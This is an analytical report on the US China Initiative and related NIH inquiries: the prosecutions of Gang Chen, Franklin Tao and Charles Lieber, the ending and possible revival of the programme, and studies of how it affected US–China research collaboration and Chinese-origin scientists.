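### Gang Chen, Franklin Tao and Charles Lieber

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with wire fraud, a false statement and failing to report a foreign bank account. They accused him of leaving Chinese ties off a 2017 application to the Department of Energy. A year later they dropped the case. Thomas (2022) explained in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* that the department had told prosecutors it did not require Chen to disclose those ties, and that knowing about them would not have changed its decision to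 fund him.

Prosecutors could have asked the department that question before they charged him. Chen accused them of failing to obtain and hand over evidence in his favour. He had turned down a deal that required no guilty plea, because he feared it would not clear his name and he might have to incriminate others. MIT supported him throughout, but the Cleveland Clinic fired Qing Wang right after his arrest. Prosecutors later dropped Wang's case too.

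The evidence that Franklin Tao had concealed something was much stronger. Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had won a place in a Chinese talent programme, and Fuzhou University sent him draft contracts for a five-year, full-time post. *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (Moritz, 2024), the appeals court's opinion, describes how he asked a Kansas colleague about splitting his time with a second university but said it was in Germany. He then obtained a semester free of teaching, recruited researchers for a laboratory in Fuzhou, and left the disclosure section of his annual university form blank. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he ever finalised a contract.

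The case had begun with a false alarm. A visiting scholar, angry about the authorship of a paper, had demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she did. The FBI found no espionage but learned about Fuzhou, and prosecutors brought ten charges, which fell away in four stages:

1. Prosecutors dropped two before the trial in March 2022.
2. The jury acquitted him of four and convicted him of four.
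3. The trial judge threw out three of the convictions, all for wire fraud, because prosecutors had not proved a scheme to deprive the university or the agencies of money or property.
4. In July 2024 the appeals court reversed the last conviction, for a false statement, because no agency had a funding decision to make when he submitted the form.

The appeals court assumed that Tao's form was false and decided only that the falsehood was immaterial. One judge dissented, arguing that the falsehood was material because the form concerned something the agencies would want to know when awarding grants. The reasoning on wire fraud is also less secure now that *Kousisis* has removed the need to prove a financial loss. A professor who hid a similar post today and then applied for a new grant could expect a harder defence.

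Tao said he had lived through the 1,786 days since his arrest "with fear and desperation", the South China Morning Post reported. At the time of the ruling, he was asking the University of Kansas for his job back, according to Times Higher Education's *Kansas chemist gets final acquittal in China ties case* (2024).

Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department and is not of Chinese descent, was the best-known academic convicted at trial. His 2012 contract with Wuhan University of Technology offered up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research. In 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had asked him to join the Thousand Talents Plan. In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict him on all six counts, two for false statements and four for hiding income and a bank account from the tax authorities.

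Prosecutors asked for Lieber to serve 90 days in prison and pay a $150,000 fine. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying* (2023). He also had to pay $33,600 in restitution. Unlike Chen and Tao, Lieber had lied in answer to a direct question from federal agents, so the jury did not have to interpret a vague form. Prosecutors also had not charged him with fraud.

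### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

Far more scientists lost their jobs through inquiries by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, than went to prison. NIH staff compared grant documents with published papers, looking for undeclared foreign affiliations and funding. They also received tips from the FBI and reports from universities. When NIH had concerns, it wrote to the scientist's employer, which could investigate and decide what to do.

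*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH had received allegations against 721 scientists by June 12, 2026, and had contacted employers about 273 of them. The cases peaked in 2019, and about nine in ten involved China.

| Outcome | Scientists, out of 273 |
|---|---|
| At least one serious disclosure violation | 236 |
| Removal from reviewing other people's applications | 214 |
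| Removal from NIH grants | 179 |
| Dismissal or resignation (included in the row above) | 122 |
| Review still open | 26 |
| No violation found | 10 |
| Criminal conviction | 3 |

About 40 scientists lost or left their jobs for each one convicted. The figures combine firings and resignations, and some of those who resigned may have left for other reasons. NIH also set its own definition of a serious violation, such as failing to declare a grant or talent award. A scientist could commit such a violation without the intent to deceive that a criminal court would require.

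Universities had strong reasons to cooperate because they depend on federal grants. Randy Katz, then outgoing vice chancellor for research at Berkeley, told Congress that agencies were punishing people without adequate due process. He described a researcher he considered innocent who agreed not to apply for grants for a time, to avoid displeasing the agency. Thomas reported that the National Science Foundation's own inquiries had led to 24 grant suspensions and 16 terminations by 2021.

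NIH softened its tone in August 2024, when its director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged a "difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian colleagues who might feel targeted. NIH would not say whether her statement was an apology, according to the Health Care Compliance Association's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024).

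### What Olsen ended and what he kept

Matt Olsen took over the Justice Department's National Security Division in the autumn of 2021 and soon began a review of the China Initiative. On February 23, 2022, in the speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) announced that he was ending the initiative and replacing it with a broader strategy covering Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

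He cited scientists, who had complained of a chilling effect, and civil rights groups, which had told him that the programme encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent. He said that by grouping cases under one country's name, the department had helped create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China.

Olsen defended the department's actions as driven by "genuine national security concerns", and Ambrose reported that Olsen had detected no racial bias. This finding deserves limited weight because Olsen described his review as forward-looking, asking mainly whether the programme still served the department's needs, and his speech did not compare how prosecutors had treated defendants of different backgrounds. He also did not address complaints that particular investigations had violated defendants' rights.

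He introduced closer supervision of academic cases. His division would work with the FBI to weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, and any connection to national or economic security, before deciding between criminal charges and a civil or administrative penalty. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures and settled matters with the funding agency would be less likely to face prosecution. Because these were principles for using the department's discretion and changed no statute, a later administration could drop them without asking Congress.

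Olsen kept the pending prosecutions, saying that he was "comfortable with those cases as they stand", but they went badly for the department. Courts overturned all of Tao's convictions. Zhengdong Cheng of Texas A&M pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The third academic then awaiting trial, the mathematician Mingqing Xiao of Southern Illinois University, defeated every charge about his federal grant, but a jury convicted him over an unreported Chinese bank account. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison. Thomas (2022) reported in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* that he got a year's probation and a $600 fine. If Olsen had applied his new tests to all three men, he might have sent at least Xiao's case to the tax authorities.

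Democrats in Congress mostly welcomed the change, and Republicans attacked it. Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, said it showed that the Biden administration did not understand the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. Rubio had already objected when prosecutors dropped the charges against Chen.

### The Heritage Foundation's defence

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published the fullest defence of the programme nine days after the speech. In *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative*, Ellis (2022) counted 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade secret theft, 12 matters involving fraud on universities or funding bodies, and several cases of political espionage. He argued that journalists and activists had judged the whole programme by a few failures.

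That argument is sound for the cases about spying and theft. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal the design of aircraft engine fan blades from General Electric. Ellis also counted the prosecution of Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, as a success because it had alerted other companies to the risks of working with Huawei, although it ended in an agreement to drop the charges. The company itself later went to trial, and in November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted it on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The jury acquitted it of racketeering and obstruction, and Huawei's lawyer said it would appeal.

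But Olsen promised to keep prosecuting espionage, hacking and export violations, so the success of those cases does not show that he was wrong to rein in the disclosure cases. Ellis's figure of 12 disclosure matters counts every case brought, whatever its outcome, and the only academic conviction he described was Lieber's.

One of Ellis's two explanations for the failures was that intelligence agencies often refuse to let prosecutors use classified evidence, so a jury may never see the strongest proof of guilt. Outsiders cannot test this in general, but it does not fit the best-known cases. The Energy Department's account of its rules ended Chen's prosecution, and the FBI had found no espionage by Tao.

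The other explanation was that, before a presidential memorandum of January 2021, federal agencies did not have to record much of the information needed to investigate membership of talent programmes. This supports the critics' case at least as much, because if agencies had not clearly asked for the information, many researchers could have left it out without meaning to deceive anyone.

He also replied to the charge of racial profiling, writing that Chinese intelligence services and talent programmes deliberately recruit people of Chinese descent, so most defendants would be of Chinese descent even if prosecutors were impartial. He compared this with investigations of the Irish Republican Army, which probably involved more Irish Americans than others. NIH gives a similar explanation for its own figures, in which 202 of the 273 scientists identified as Asian.

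Recruitment can explain why so many defendants were Chinese, but it does not show whether investigators needed less evidence to pursue them. If investigators did need less, cases against Chinese defendants should have failed more often. The APA Justice list includes 15 people who allegedly hid Chinese ties. All four without Chinese names were convicted, while four of the ten others whose cases have ended were cleared. That difference would fit bias, but it could easily be chance because one group has only four people.

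The NIH figures are larger but also inconclusive. White scientists made up 19 percent of the cases that NIH staff found by checking documents, compared with 6 percent of those from the FBI. This could mean the FBI looked harder at Asian scientists. It could also reflect the FBI's interest in talent programmes, since 49 of its 53 cases involved an undeclared talent award. NIH recorded seven of the 53 scientists as neither Asian nor white, perhaps often because they had not stated their race. If all seven were white, the gap would disappear.

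Ellis was probably right that the programme made universities more careful. He credited the Justice and Education departments with getting universities to report more than $6.5 billion in previously undisclosed foreign funding, some of it from Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Clearer rules and civil penalties could also have improved reporting, without criminal charges against professors.

### Civil claims and repayments

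The government's evidence was better suited to civil claims than to prosecutions. In a civil case, the government normally has to show only that its account is more likely than not true, and the defendant is usually an institution that would rather pay than risk its federal funding. The University of Delaware, for example, settled a civil claim over its NASA grant.

Valdez and colleagues list three civil settlements over NIH grants, two with the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan and one with the Cleveland Clinic. The Cleveland Clinic paid more than $7 million over allegations of undisclosed foreign funding, although prosecutors had failed to make a criminal case against its researcher Qing Wang.

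Most repayments did not involve the Justice Department. Institutions returned or agreed to return about $39.6 million in 55 NIH cases. The Justice Department settled six of those cases, worth $17.7 million, through criminal or civil action, and NIH secured the other repayments through administrative procedures.

### Visas, borders and biological samples

The first wave of visa prosecutions collapsed in July 2021, when the Justice Department dropped charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties on their visa applications. It said they had already been detained for longer than their likely sentences. Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal authorities have again charged several Chinese researchers at American universities, this time often over what they brought or sent across the border.

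In November 2025 agents at Chicago's O'Hare airport arrested Youhuang Xiang, a biologist at Indiana University, and accused him of smuggling *E. coli* samples and concealing that he belonged to the Chinese Communist Party. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty to smuggling in April 2026 and was deported, according to *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). Zaosong Zheng, a researcher at Harvard, had faced a similar charge during the China Initiative. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement and agreed not to return to the United States for at least ten years.

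Cases like these are easier to prove than grant fraud because prosecutors can show the jury a package and a customs declaration. They also tend to end quickly. A foreign researcher in custody, who has probably lost their visa anyway, has little reason to wait months for a trial when pleading guilty means going home, so courts seldom examine whether the material was dangerous or the omission was deliberate.

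The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, reports in *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (2026) that the government has prosecuted five Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan. The article is about Danhao Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the university who died in March 2026, shortly after federal agents questioned him.

Prosecuting technology theft also remains a priority, especially in AI. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert advanced servers to China in breach of export controls, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors still have difficulty proving a link to the Chinese state. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August 2026 the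 judge upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

An indictment of December 1, 2026 concerns alleged activity closer to policy exchanges. A grand jury in Michigan charged Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, with acting as an unregistered agent of China and lying to federal agents. Prosecutors allege that from about 2022 she met current and former US officials to gather information for Chinese intelligence, using a Beijing think tank as cover, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and the announcement does not accuse the Americans she met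 of any crime. But Track 2 talks also bring former officials together with Chinese think tanks, and Americans who take part may now have to expect FBI questions about their Chinese counterparts.

### Is there a "China Initiative 2.0"?

House Republicans tried to bring the programme back by name. In September 2025 the Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with an accompanying report directing the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, defended the provision as necessary to counter Chinese theft of technology. Asian American members of Congress organised a letter against it, supported by 82 groups, and lawmakers removed the language in January 2026 before the bill passed. NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* describes the removal as blocking the programme.

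Removing the instruction to revive the China Initiative did not forbid the Justice Department to revive it, and the original programme had not needed a vote in Congress.

In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now represents researchers, told an online panel that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He said he had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of scientists with links to China (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, South China Morning Post). The authorities had searched the homes of some of his clients and stopped others at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which he said attracts less attention and works better.

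Fisher is well placed to notice a change, but people come to him because they are under investigation, so a busier practice does not show how much investigations have risen nationally. Nobody has published a national total. The arrests of Chinese researchers since early 2025 and NASA's 2025 restriction on Chinese nationals support his claim.

The NIH figures do not show a return to the old disclosure cases. By March 2025, Valdez and colleagues had counted 263 cases in which NIH contacted an employer. Their count reached 271 in December, and the total was 273 by June 2026. Ten new cases in 15 months is few compared with the 158 that NIH opened in 2018 and 2019. Allegations rose faster, from 667 to 721, but NIH acted on few of them, and referrals from the FBI have declined. If a second China Initiative exists, it relies less on grant forms than the first did.

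Officials justify the new cases by pointing to the Chinese government's conduct. Jerome Gorgon, the US attorney in Detroit, called Jin's alleged behaviour "part of an alarming pattern" when he announced the charges against her. The head of the FBI's Detroit office said China was still using a range of tactics to collect information. Neither addressed the complaint that investigators single out people of Chinese descent.

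Democrats raised that complaint at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China in June 2026. One of them, Greg Stanton of Arizona, also noted that the administration had dismantled federal offices that tracked foreign influence, which does not suggest a single coordinated campaign. Critics of the present cases have no programme to ask the Justice Department to end, whereas the China Initiative had a list of goals and an official in charge who could review it and shut it down.

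An American professor who has left a Chinese post off a grant form will now most likely face an inquiry by the funding agency, and can lose the grant and perhaps the job as a result. Chinese citizens face a greater risk of arrest, particularly when they travel, because border officers can search luggage without a warrant and giving an officer a false answer can itself be a crime.

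## Did researchers work less with China because of the investigations?

Joint research between the United States and China weakened after 2018. Scientists with Chinese co-authors received fewer citations and less federal money than comparable colleagues, and researchers of Chinese descent in the United States published less. Fear of investigation was one of the causes, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of the pandemic, the trade war and worsening relations. In one large study, the decline began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative.

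### What researchers said

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022, around the time the Initiative ended. Almost all were professors. They conducted the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to the arrest of Gang Chen, the MIT engineer.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
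|---|---|
| Finds it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Does not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worries about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Has thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wants to avoid applying for federal grants (only those who had held one) | 45% |
| Is afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feels unwelcome | 35% |

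The 72 percent who did not feel safe include 21 percent who were unsure, so about half said they felt unsafe. When asked why, 67 percent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent cited anti-Asian violence, which prosecutors did not cause.

The answers about grants relate more closely to the disclosure cases. Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 percent feared that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Applying for a grant is lawful, so avoiding grants out of these fears is a chilling effect in the strict sense.

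Engineers and computer scientists, the category that includes AI researchers, were among the most worried. Their odds of being afraid to conduct research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists, and their odds of wanting to avoid federal grants were about 1.6 times as high. The difference in avoiding grants disappeared when Xie and colleagues controlled for how fearful each person was. Engineers and computer scientists were no more likely than the others to think about leaving the country.

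Universities had also become less encouraging of work with China. Of the roughly 920 people who answered the question, 80 percent said their university had encouraged collaboration in China before 2018, but only 3.4 percent said it still did. A professor who did not personally fear the FBI may therefore have dropped a Chinese project because the university no longer supported it.

The Committee of 100 (2021), a non-profit organisation of Chinese Americans, ran a survey with the University of Arizona that also covered scientists of other backgrounds. Jenny Lee, who studies higher education at Arizona, led the research. Between May and July 2021, her team emailed every scientist with a Chinese name at 83 leading universities and an equal number of randomly chosen others. The team received 1,949 replies, a response rate of 6.8 percent.

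Among the Chinese scientists, 50.7 percent feared surveillance by the US government, compared with 11.7 percent of the non-Chinese scientists. Xie and colleagues report that 42.1 percent of the Chinese respondents said FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay in the United States. Stanford News (2021) reported that some scientists had moved to research topics less likely to attract attention.

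In the survey by Lee's team, 16 percent of scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Of those, 61.2 percent said they wanted to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators because of the Initiative, which was the most common reason. They make up about one in ten of the scientists with recent projects involving China, a much smaller share than the 65 percent in the other survey who worried about such projects, although the two surveys asked different groups.

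### How far to trust the surveys

The survey may exaggerate the harm for two reasons. People who feel threatened by an investigation are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and nobody knows how many people saw this one and ignored it, because the Scholar Forum had its members and 11 professional associations forward it. Xie and colleagues warn that respondents also knew the survey's purpose and may have answered to suit it.

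The sample was also unrepresentative. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35 percent of it, but only 18 percent of a comparable group in Census Bureau data, and the respondents were older than that group. Engineers and senior professors were the most inclined to avoid federal grants, so the overall figure is probably too high for Chinese-origin academics as a whole.

A smaller survey by University of Michigan researchers, which had a better response rate, partly supports the Scholar Forum's results. It found a similar level of fear, though respondents seemed somewhat less inclined to act on it. In the summer of 2021 the researchers invited 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities, and 32 percent replied. Of these, 59 percent felt unsafe, slightly more than in the Forum's survey. But 28 percent had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 34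 percent of the Forum's whole sample, and 32 percent had thought about moving to Asia, compared with 46 percent.

These surveys are good evidence that many Chinese-origin scientists were afraid and of what they feared, but they are unreliable for estimating how many were afraid. They are even weaker evidence of what happened to research, because most people who consider leaving a country stay.

### Comparing two groups over time

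Economists and other social scientists have studied records of papers, grants and careers to find out what scientists did. Most use a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose that biologists with Chinese co-authors published an average of ten papers each before 2018 and seven over the same length of time afterwards. The pandemic may explain some or all of that drop, because it closed laboratories everywhere. If biologists whose foreign co-authors were all German, and whom nobody was investigating, went from eight papers to six over the same periods, then the estimated effect of the investigations is the difference between the two drops, three minus two, or one paper per biologist.

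The groups do not have to start at the same level, but the method works only if both would have lost the same number of papers without the investigations. Researchers test this by checking whether the groups' paper counts moved in parallel in earlier years. That test cannot detect a later shock that hit only one group. If China kept foreign visitors out for longer than Germany did, biologists with Chinese colleagues might have lost the extra paper anyway, and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the loss to the investigations.

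### Papers and citations in the life sciences

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, applied the method to the NIH inquiries. On August 20, 2018, the NIH director wrote to universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. Jia and colleagues compared two groups of senior life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. They looked at both groups in 2015–2018 and 2019–2021.

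The scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and their papers received about 10 percent fewer citations. Across all fields, the number of papers hardly changed, but citations were still about 10 percent lower. The groups had followed parallel trends before 2019.

Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the work got worse after scientists lost good collaborators or because other people became less willing to cite it. Chinese scientists might be responsible for part of the fall, since research teams in China began citing American papers less often during these years, as described below. An American with many Chinese contacts would lose more citations that way than one with contacts in Germany, even if the quality of the work had not changed.

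In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), papers with Chinese co-authors fell by roughly 6 percent relative to the comparison group, and those with co-authors in other foreign countries fell by about 1 percent. Papers by Americans alone rose by about 1 percent, so domestic work made up for only part of the decline.

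This is the most direct answer to whether these scientists worked less with China, but the comparison exaggerates the fall. By definition, nobody in the comparison group had a Chinese co-author before the inquiries, so that group's count could not fall. The other group included people whose Chinese projects were ending anyway, so some gap would have opened even without the inquiries.

Overall, however, China's share of American life scientists' papers stopped growing in 2019 and then fell. China had been their main foreign partner since 2013, and most other partnerships did not follow the same pattern.

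The estimates grew as more data came in. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary by a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, reports a fall of 1.9 percent in papers and 7.1 percent in citations, based on records up to 2020. Adding data for 2021 and updating the older records raised the estimated fall in citations to about 10 percent. Joint projects take years to produce papers, so the effect could plausibly build up slowly, but the pandemic, then in its second year, may also have contributed to the larger estimate.

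Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists to find out how the inquiries might have affected research. NIH had suspended funding for two of them, one of whom had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had never been under investigation but no longer wanted to start projects in China, because any mistake in reporting them could bring serious trouble. They had to keep consulting their universities about changing rules. Some had lost access to equipment in China, or to the Chinese students they used to recruit through colleagues there. The few who felt little effect were not of Chinese heritage.

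### Students and scientists of Chinese descent

Jia and colleagues grouped scientists by their past collaborators, while Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, grouped them by ethnicity, which they inferred from names. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues also looked for changes over a different period, from 2016, when Donald Trump was campaigning for president partly on hostility to China, to 2019.

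The data on students come from 129,223 CVs that researchers had posted on ORCID, a public website. About 24 percent of the people who began doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019 did so in the United States. From 2016, the share among ethnically Chinese students fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to everyone else, or about 15 percent of that overall share. Among those from the top tenth of universities, it fell by 5.7 points. More of these students went to other English-speaking countries, but no more of them stayed at home.

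Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students in this way between 2016 and 2019. The figure is rough because people who post a CV on ORCID tend to publish more than those who don't.

The share of ethnically Chinese graduates who stayed in the United States for their first job also fell by 3.6 percentage points, or 4 percent, relative to other graduates.

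Flynn and colleagues then compared 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers already working in the United States with 228,139 others who had similar careers before 2013. After 2016 the Chinese group published about 8 percent fewer papers than expected, and about 11 percent fewer in American journals. They also stopped publishing altogether at a 10 percent higher rate. Output may have fallen partly because student numbers fell, since professors of Chinese descent often rely on Chinese doctoral students to staff their laboratories.

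American research teams as a whole went on citing Chinese papers as often as before, but teams with an ethnically Chinese member cited them less. There is no obvious scientific reason for the difference, and Flynn and colleagues suspect that these teams were trying not to draw attention to a connection with China.

Chinese teams reduced the share of their references that went to American papers, relative to British ones. The fall was largest for recent, cutting-edge work. If Chinese scientists had come to need foreign research less, the share going to British papers should have fallen as much.

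### Scientists in China

Aghion and colleagues compared researchers in China who had often written papers with Americans, and never with Europeans, with researchers there who had done the opposite. After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by 6 percent relative to the second's, and the number of papers it published in the most-cited journals fell by about 9 percent. The total number of papers fell only slightly.

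The researchers who lost American partners did not find equally well-cited ones elsewhere, so the average citation count of their co-authors fell. The drop was largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

Aghion and colleagues extrapolate from this to Chinese science as a whole. They estimate that without the restrictions, China would have published about 72,000 papers in the leading journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, but only about 4 percent more papers in total. This assumes that losing an American co-author hurt researchers across China as much as it hurt those in the sample. They also note that Moxin Li and Yang Wang found a considerably smaller effect with a similar design.

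Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in output among Chinese researchers who relied on American science. This conflicts less with the other result than it appears to, because they defined reliance by which papers the researchers cited, and researchers can keep reading American journals without an American colleague. Their data also end in 2019, when most projects begun before the China Initiative would still have been producing papers.

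### Federal money and changes of topic

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared the funding of two groups of scientists in the United States. The first was 6,926 scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. The second was 13,685 who had worked only with other foreigners, matched to the first group by field, career stage, publication record and funding history. From 2019 onwards, the scientists with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group's funding would predict. Their funding from all sources fell by about 11 percent, though that figure narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

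Award records do not show whether these scientists were turned down or stopped applying. The surveys suggest that some stopped applying. Applications to the National Science Foundation also fell by 17 percent between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists, but most of those years came before the China Initiative. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that reviewers marked down applicants with Chinese connections, but they had no data to test it.

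The scientists with Chinese colleagues also changed research topics more. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals each scientist cited in new papers with those cited in earlier ones. A physicist who switches from citing semiconductor journals to citing journals on fluids has made a large change. Gang Chen made roughly that change after his case.

Changing topic seemed to help scientists keep their funding. Those who moved to new subjects received about as much federal money as their matched counterparts, while those who kept their old subjects accounted for the losses. The grants may have caused the moves, though, because a scientist who gets a grant in a new area will start publishing there. Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that many had changed subject before their next grant arrived.

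Li and colleagues found that the protection did not extend to Asian scientists or to those early in their careers. In politically sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, scientists who changed topic lost even more.

A few scientists gave up research. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of those with Chinese colleagues were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of other scientists. The losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Asian scientists made up 56 percent of the group with Chinese colleagues but 64 percent of the members of that group who stopped publishing.

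### Departures for China

Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who ran an AI research centre at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China. He went on to head the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. An article that circulated on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him back.

To see how common such moves were, Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later published only from China.

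| Field | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 85 | 110 | 196 | 298 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 193 | 279 | 416 | 639 |
| Life science | 192 | 294 | 393 | 478 |
| Social science and other | 20 | 32 | 57 | 75 |
| All fields | 490 | 715 | 1,062 | 1,490 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that departures sped up after 2018. The annual total did rise by more between 2018 and 2021 (428) than between 2015 and 2018 (347), but percentage growth slowed from 49 to 40 percent. Departures had been climbing steeply for years while China spent heavily on attracting scientists, and the totals for 2021 are close to what that trend alone would have produced.

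Some of these people may not have moved at all. A scientist who already lived in China but still listed an American university on papers would count as leaving when he or she stopped listing it. Investigators were looking for such double affiliations, which gave researchers a new reason to drop one. The pandemic, on the other hand, lowered the count by stopping some people from leaving. One respondent to the survey, a US citizen who had quit a university post, said his family would have left for good if they could have travelled.

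Jia and colleagues also found signs that life scientists with Chinese co-authors became more likely to leave after 2018, but too few left to affect the results on papers and citations. China's recruitment of scientists explains much of the outflow, and we can't tell from these counts how much the investigations added. The 1,490 departures are few compared with the 5,730 Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020 alone. The share who left was also far below the 61 percent who had thought about leaving.

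### Was it the investigations?

The pandemic cannot explain Flynn and colleagues' findings, because their data stop in 2019. It is a bigger problem for studies with later data, since China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries. Jia and colleagues point out that the gap they found opened in 2019 and that leaving out papers about Covid made no difference. This makes the pandemic a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because papers from 2019 collected many of their citations in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic could already have changed whose work researchers read. Aghion and colleagues have a better defence, because China's border closures kept out Europeans as well as Americans and so should have hurt both groups they compare.

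Visa rules are not a strong alternative explanation for the fall in Chinese student enrolment. The State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields in 2018, which may have deterred some, but enrolment had already been falling for two years. Flynn and colleagues also cite data in which student visa refusals for Chinese applicants did not jump in 2016 relative to those for other nationalities.

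Chinese policy also changed in March 2020, when the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. The Quincy Institute describes a turn towards scientific nationalism in both countries. But a general retreat from foreign journals would also have reduced work with Europeans, whose share of co-authors on Chinese papers kept rising while the American share fell.

That leaves the American measures themselves, whose effects the studies do little to separate. The tariffs, the tighter visas, the NIH letter and the China Initiative all date from 2018. Aghion and colleagues use the name "China Initiative" for all the restrictions that the Trump administration placed on joint research that year, and Li and colleagues treat everything after 2018 as one period. A title or abstract that attributes an effect to the Initiative can therefore mislead readers who take the name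 to mean only the Justice Department's program.

Flynn and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that prosecutions were not the main cause. Enrolment and output began to fall in 2016. The falls were about as large for researchers who had no co-authors, grants or past addresses in China and did not habitually cite Chinese work as for those with such connections. There was even a fall of about 5.5 percent among people with a Chinese surname and a Western first name, many of whom were probably born in the United States. Investigators looking for undisclosed Chinese jobs would have had no reason to investigate them. Enrolment also fell at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones, although federal prosecutors operate in both.

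Flynn and colleagues conclude that people stayed away because they perceived hostility, before any rule required them to. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but not the first year of the decline. Most students who started in autumn 2016 had applied by the beginning of that year, before Trump won the Republican nomination, so something else must have contributed to the earliest part of the decline.

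There is also evidence that the NIH inquiries had a separate effect. Among scientists with Chinese co-authors, the decline began in 2019, soon after the NIH letter, rather than in 2016. It was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, as would be expected if scientists feared losing it. It was even larger in fields with many Chinese collaborations, but any dispute between the two countries could have produced that pattern.

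If the inquiries did cause the decline, they did so mainly through fear. The 273 scientists whose employers NIH contacted equal less than 1 percent of the group with Chinese co-authors, too few to account for the average decline even if all of them had stopped publishing. Jia and colleagues also found that scientists at universities where the press had reported an investigation did no worse than those elsewhere. The data are consistent either with fear spreading evenly through the national news or with local cases not mattering much.

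The two dates can be reconciled because the studies measured different groups. Hostility from 2016 could have affected people because of their names, while the investigations from 2018 could have affected people because of their collaborators. If so, wider tension explains most of the loss of students and the fall in output among people with no Chinese connections, and the investigations explain some of the abandoned projects, avoidance of federal grants and lost citations among scientists who had worked with China.

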